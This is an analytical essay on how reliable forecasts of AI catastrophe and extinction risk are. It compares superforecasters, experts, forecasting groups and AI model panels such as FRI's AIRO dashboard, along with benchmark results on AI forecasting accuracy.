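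The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI, but that alone doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk is too low, since assuming AGI by 2070 raised their median only to 1%. The results across all 38 questions don't support either group's view of the risk over the other's. FRI sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their long-run forecasts for several dangers, but the correlations between accuracy and these forecasts were all close to zero.

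More questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

### Clancy's case for the superforecasters

Clancy had to consider which group to believe when assessing whether society should speed up science, since new discoveries might help people make engineered pandemics. By Clancy's calculations, the XPT experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk from such pandemics of about 0.023%, 143 times the risk implied by the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are right.

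Part of Clancy's evidence is that the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave low risk estimates. Among superforecasters, the best 20% at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst 20% put it at 7%. For experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This pattern may come partly from how the tournament measured errors, as the top predictors' AI forecasts showed.

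Clancy also suspects the experts of general pessimism. The third of XPT participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Since AI has nothing to do with asteroids, Clancy infers that some people are pessimistic in general. Pessimists might choose to study catastrophes, but optimists have no obvious reason to take up forecasting. If they did, competing in a tournament would correct their optimism.

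That argument is incomplete because it compares worried people with unworried people rather than experts with superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters gave identical medians for extinction from natural causes, which should have differed if general pessimism explained the experts' figures for AI. Tournaments also correct optimism only about events that happen often enough to show that optimistic forecasts were wrong.

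Besides Rhys's survey, Clancy uses the track record of a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. There was apparently one attack in that period, while the estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks using their low ends, 2.75 using their midpoints and 5.4 using their high ends.

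The single attack is strong evidence against only the high estimates. If attacks occur independently, the chance of exactly one is 36% when the expected number is 1.23, 18% when it is 2.75 and 2.4% when it is 5.4. One attack is therefore twice as likely under the low estimates as under the midpoints, and about fifteen times as likely as under the high estimates. No superforecasters took part, so the result can at most suggest that experts overestimate such risks. Clancy links this result to superforecasters by noting that their median in the XPT was close to the 15th to 20th percentile of the experts' answers. But most biological attacks would fall far short of causing a pandemic, and someone who overestimates the number of small attacks may still underestimate the chance of an enormous one.

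Even if Clancy's three-to-one odds in favor of the superforecasters are right, the resulting risk estimate is far higher than theirs. If their yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% gets three-quarters of the weight and the experts' 0.023% gets one-quarter, the average is about 0.006%, which is 36 times the superforecasters' figure. Clancy accepts that a small chance of a very bad outcome could dominate the decision, but is reluctant to base policy on a calculation so far from historical experience. Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pursuing both.

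### Accurate forecasters with high estimates

Not all successful forecasters give low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records in public contests, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before AI was capable of this. Almost all its members gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070.

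A takeover need not kill anyone, so the 25% is not directly comparable with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction or 2.13% for a catastrophe. Still, the two groups clearly had different expectations of AI. Samotsvety gave an 81% chance of "transformative AI" by 2100. The XPT superforecasters gave only a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before then, which is one common definition of transformative AI.

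Samotsvety's forecasting record doesn't show that its high estimate of AI risk is right. Only 13 people contributed, and the group had recruited some members through friends, which gave it more links to effective altruism than if it had chosen members for accuracy alone. Most had read Carlsmith's published estimate of the risk. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* was puzzled that the public forecasting site Metaculus, where many good forecasters also compete, gave 2% to 2.5%. Forecasters with good short-range records can evidently hold very different views of AI, so the choice of which accurate forecasters to ask may matter as much as the choice between accurate forecasters and experts.

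### What a non-event can show

The Good Judgment Project's record shows little about how well people forecast rare events, because its question writers looked for events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Nassim Taleb and colleagues called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that such contests cannot measure the risk of extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that they never claimed they could. They concede that nobody had tested whether superforecasters can forecast extreme risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer.

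The XPT's figures for extinction from AI show how hard such a test would be. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.38% and another gives 3% to each of a long series of independent events. Every time an event fails to happen, the odds shift towards the lower forecast by a factor of

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) = 1.027

Each non-event favours the lower forecast of 0.38% over the higher forecast of 3% by a factor of 1.027, so it takes 87 non-events in a row to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. A single event favours the higher forecast by 3 / 0.38, or about eight to one. If one of the 87 cases were an event, the lower forecast's lead would shrink from ten to one to about 1.25 to one. Even if the lower forecast were exactly right, there would be a 28% chance of at least one event in 87 cases.

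Each extinction forecast in the XPT covered 78 years, so 87 such periods would last almost 6,800 years. Researchers could instead test the groups on 87 different rare events and learn within a few years which group judges rare events better in general. The groups' probabilities for each event would have to differ by a factor of about eight, and the events would have to be independent, unlike the effects of a single war. Even if superforecasters did better on volcanoes and bank failures, that would not show whether they were right about AI.

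A single event can also reverse a ranking of forecasters. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. For the next ten years, the nuclear experts gave an average of 5% and the non-experts gave 13%. Nobody had used nuclear weapons in combat by 2022, so the experts had the better average Brier score for the 10-year and 25-year forecasts (0.01 against 0.06). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts would have had the worse score (0.85 against 0.73). They note that nobody can know whether the world was lucky and the true risk in that period was 5% a year, or whether the risk was a billion times smaller.

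People who considered nuclear deterrence robust also scored better than those who thought it fragile. If they gave war a lower probability, they were bound to score better when no war occurred, so their scores are not independent evidence that deterrence works. Following the better scorers would also have made little difference to longer-range forecasts, since the experts gave an average probability of 40% to the use of nuclear weapons within 100 years and the non-experts gave 42%.

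*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more extreme example of the problem. Its example has two forecasters who both know the exact probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "empirically undetectable".

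The numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event that rare, about a thousand would be enough. That project would be large but possible, so "undetectable" is too strong a word for rare events in general.

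Track records can't show who best judged the risk of extinction itself. Nobody would survive to score a forecast of extinction that came true, so whoever gave the lowest probability will always have the best score, however great the danger was.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should ignore estimates of existential risk from AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or their own judgement. For asteroids, scientists have both frequencies and a theory. They can estimate how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, and they can use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates for AI "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they find neither relevant frequencies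 nor a reliable theory, which leaves forecasters with only their judgement.

They support this with the spread of answers in the XPT. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. Participants wrote long explanations but included no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* similarly says that the tournament's long-range forecasts read "more like opinion polls".

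Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on political grounds. They argue that a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly is restricting people's freedom, and owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. A guess is not enough, even from someone with a good record of forecasting elections. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind companies or academics using such forecasts, and they think forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, can help governments.

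Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that published estimates are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for wrongly calling an event impossible, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to choose the high end of their range. This point is doubtful, because the XPT could not apply that score to forecasts about 2100, and superforecasters trying to win earlier contests seem to have given probabilities that were too low. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they hold that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

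A reader of the essay commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or, as the essay says, would make the risk worse. The essay recommends policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. The reader asked why governments should not also insist on policies that would do good if the risk were high.

This is a serious problem for the essay's recommendation. Suppose a safety test for AI models is worth its cost only if the risk of extinction is above 0.1%. Both groups' medians in the XPT were above that, but a government that followed the essay would refuse to use a probability and so would reject the test, just as it would if it assumed a very low risk.

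Taleb wanted governments to take strong precautions against extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that a government has to decide which warnings to take seriously, and that this always involves judging how likely the danger is, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without such judgments, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop genetically modified crops or a particle collider. They ask what a US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if advisers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether evidence of the advisers' past accuracy would have made the president more likely to act.

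Defenders of forecasting also value how forecasts change as news comes in. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while commentators still disagreed about whether to expect a war. Russia invaded on 24 February. But the question had a clear answer within about a year, so this example doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to forecasts on questions with no precedent and no answer anyone can check.

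Another reader of their essay raised a problem that better forecasters would not solve. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect asteroids, which gives governments a clear baseline for deciding how much to do. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of their normal business. Two forecasters could agree fully about the technology and still give 0.38% and 3% because one expects people to work harder at making it safe. If a government did less about safety because of the lower estimate, the risk might rise above that estimate.

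In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) is more concerned with the purpose of the numbers than with their accuracy. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% risk "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford thinks people often make predictions to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and that even an accurate prediction may not help anybody decide what to do. For example, planners at a large maker of mainframe computers once forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider whether it would come from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, which was what their company needed to know.

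A government that learned that the risk from AI was exactly 3% would still not know whether to guard first against engineered pathogens, AI-controlled weapons or systems that resist being shut down. FRI's nuclear study partly addressed this problem by asking which policies would reduce the danger most, and experts and superforecasters agreed on the answer.

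## Forecasts of catastrophe by AI models

On 11 September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes every week. These forecasts could be useful evidence about whether experts or superforecasters are closer to the truth if the models are accurate and reach their figures independently of people, but they add very little if the models mostly repeat what people have written.

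### How AIRO works

AIRO uses four models, which FRI chooses by taking the highest-scoring eligible model from each model family on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, all from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The main questions concern an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, either from any cause or with AI as the "proximate cause", over periods from six months to the end of the century. Other questions cover human disempowerment through AI and the total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Thresholds for total harm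 can be met through either deaths or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, so a cyberattack could meet one without killing anyone.

The published forecast is the median of the four models' answers, which for an even number is the average of the middle two.

### The first forecasts

The table compares AIRO's forecasts of 10 September 2026 with those of LEAP's experts, who answered similar questions in May and June.

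| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause: AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause: LEAP experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

AIRO's median forecast for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, three times the experts' figure. The four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The other two must both have given at least 4.5% to produce that median, so three models were fairly close together and Opus 5 was nearer to the human experts.

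With so few models, the median depends heavily on which ones are on the panel. If FRI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a model that agreed with Opus 5, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. The panel will change whenever a company releases a model that scores high enough, so a jump on the dashboard may not reflect any news about the risk.

The forecasts pass the simplest tests of coherence, since they rise with the length of the period and the risk from AI is always below the total. But subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves a risk of 0.03% in the first twelve months, then about 0.18% a year until the end of 2030, and about 0.09% a year from then until 2050. There is no obvious reason for the risk from causes such as nuclear war and pandemics to rise sixfold in the autumn of 2027, when the first twelve months end. Some of the jump may come from disasters that start within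 a year but take longer to kill a tenth of humanity, and subtracting medians for separate questions gives only an approximate result. The models may also give very small numbers for any question about the next twelve months, much as people's answers depend on how a question is asked.

### What faster progress would change

AIRO also tests how the forecasts depend on AI's abilities. Each model predicts the highest score any AI will have on the Epoch index in six months, then forecasts the risks if the score is above or below that prediction. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score that it had given a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, its forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That would raise AIRO's 0.47% to about 0.67%. The LEAP experts' median for 2030 differed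 more than twelvefold between slow and rapid progress, but their scenarios covered all progress to 2030 rather than one score that was somewhat higher than expected.

These conditional forecasts deserve less trust than the others. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, spoke to people at FRI about them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in FRI's tests about a year earlier, apparently because they didn't entirely understand what a conditional question means. The people at FRI thought AI had improved but was still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. They expected results from a new benchmark within months.

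Even an accurate conditional forecast wouldn't show that faster progress *causes* more danger. A high score in March might reflect a race between companies, and the race, rather than the faster progress, could make a catastrophe more likely. FRI is studying the difference between conditional and causal forecasts with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike in the real world, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

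### The parity claim

FRI takes AI forecasts seriously mainly because of ForecastBench, its benchmark for comparing AI systems with people. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, made by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test did not detect a difference, but this does not show that there is none.

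Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. FRI considers market questions the better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. On dataset questions, a machine has an advantage because it can look up and process a lot of data.

AIRO doesn't use Cassi's system, which divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, so the parity result is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of AIRO's panel.

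### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters' scores in the comparison were two years old. They date from July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project found that teams did better than individuals. The superforecasters in the comparison also answered different questions from the ones AI systems answer now, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty.

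FRI had listed the age of the baseline as a caveat. It acknowledged that its statistical extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and said that the overlapping confidence intervals were more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another single round would only "reset the clock", and proposed a continuous contest in which people could update their forecasts.

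Superforecasters on the LEAP panel also complained that an AI system could pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who expected this to happen eventually, because FRI tests several systems every two weeks. This is a fair objection to reading much into the first system to pass, but it is less persuasive now that systems from several companies have come close.

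Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions require much judgement. Two of FRI's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Someone with sports statistics or climate records could forecast either well.

### What a copied price would score

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, taken ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system could therefore do well by repeating human traders' estimates.

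Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well. The benchmark's index gives 100 for perfect forecasts and 50 for answering 50% to everything.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

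Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None clearly beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some cited them when explaining their forecasts.

FRI told Dominus that it scores the leading AI systems against the market price on the day forecasts are due, because those systems have tools for finding current information. A system can rank above the market only by improving on that price. This sensible rule makes it hard to dismiss Cassi's result as copying the market. FRI had already disclosed how much the price helps.

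The baseline models' results matter more for forecasts of catastrophe. When they weren't given the market price, these models were hardly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. They lacked the research tools that AIRO gives its models, so AIRO's forecasts should be better informed. But for a catastrophe in 2100, the closest substitute for a market price is a published estimate from an expert or a superforecaster.

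### People and machines on Metaculus

Metaculus provides a more recent comparison, in which professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026.

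In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. By November, Alexander was citing the Cup as an example of AI equalling or beating the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

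Together, these results make it likely that the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Like the superforecasters' own record, though, these results are weak evidence of accuracy on rare events. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the benchmark includes some unlikely events, but a 5% chance is about 13 times the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI.

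### Whether the models are independent witnesses

Language models learn from human writing, including published estimates of AI risk, and AIRO's models can also find those estimates online. The models may therefore agree with one another, or with people, because they share sources.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey's general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The models had no web access.

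| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgements, and thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train the models. This would explain the narrow range, because averages of the same large body of text will be similar even if the people who wrote it disagree wildly. If so, the agreement is not the strong evidence of a findable answer that it would be if 241 people had studied the question separately. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and their median happens to equal Ord's well-known estimate for AI.

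Shared sources greatly reduce the value of asking more models. If each of n forecasts has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation ρ is 0.8, the average of four models is about as reliable as the average of 1.2 independent forecasters, and using 241 models raises that figure only to 1.25. Nobody knows the correlation for forecasts of catastrophe, but the Metaculus results also suggest that adding more models does little by itself to improve a forecast. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, a much larger margin than for the team of the best ten.

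AIRO's forecasts for 2100 are also suspiciously close to those of the XPT's experts. The experts gave medians of 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 20% for one from any cause, and AIRO's figures are 12.3% and 19%. The superforecasters, whose accuracy AI systems are supposed to have matched, gave 2.13% and 9%. AIRO's closeness to the experts could be a coincidence, since the models' figures for 2050 vary fivefold and they evidently don't all repeat one number. But it would be unwise to count AIRO as independent support for the experts without knowing how much the models relied on the experts' published figures.

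Alexander says that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In Alexander's example, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as an average of human opinion. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. More capable models might have more information about what AI can do, but Kauk stresses that the results don't show this. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together, perhaps because their training data overlapped more.

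Giving a model more time to reason hardly changed its estimate but widened its stated range of uncertainty, mostly by raising the upper end. Repeating the question and averaging the answers mattered more. A single answer had a reliability of only 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that a model gives the same answer every time, while the average of five answers reached 0.85. Small weekly changes in automated forecasts may therefore be noise unless the organisers average enough runs.

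Kauk used only one English prompt, so the study can't show how much the wording matters. Testing other wordings would be cheap, since all 3,330 queries cost about $35. Researchers could ask the same models for odds and give them examples of rare events. That change lowered the public's median for extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Kauk also suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training data to see whether its answer changes. A quicker test would be to stop AIRO's models from reading such estimates during their web searches. If their forecasts changed a lot, the models must have been relying on the estimates they found. If not, they could still be drawing on estimates learned in training.
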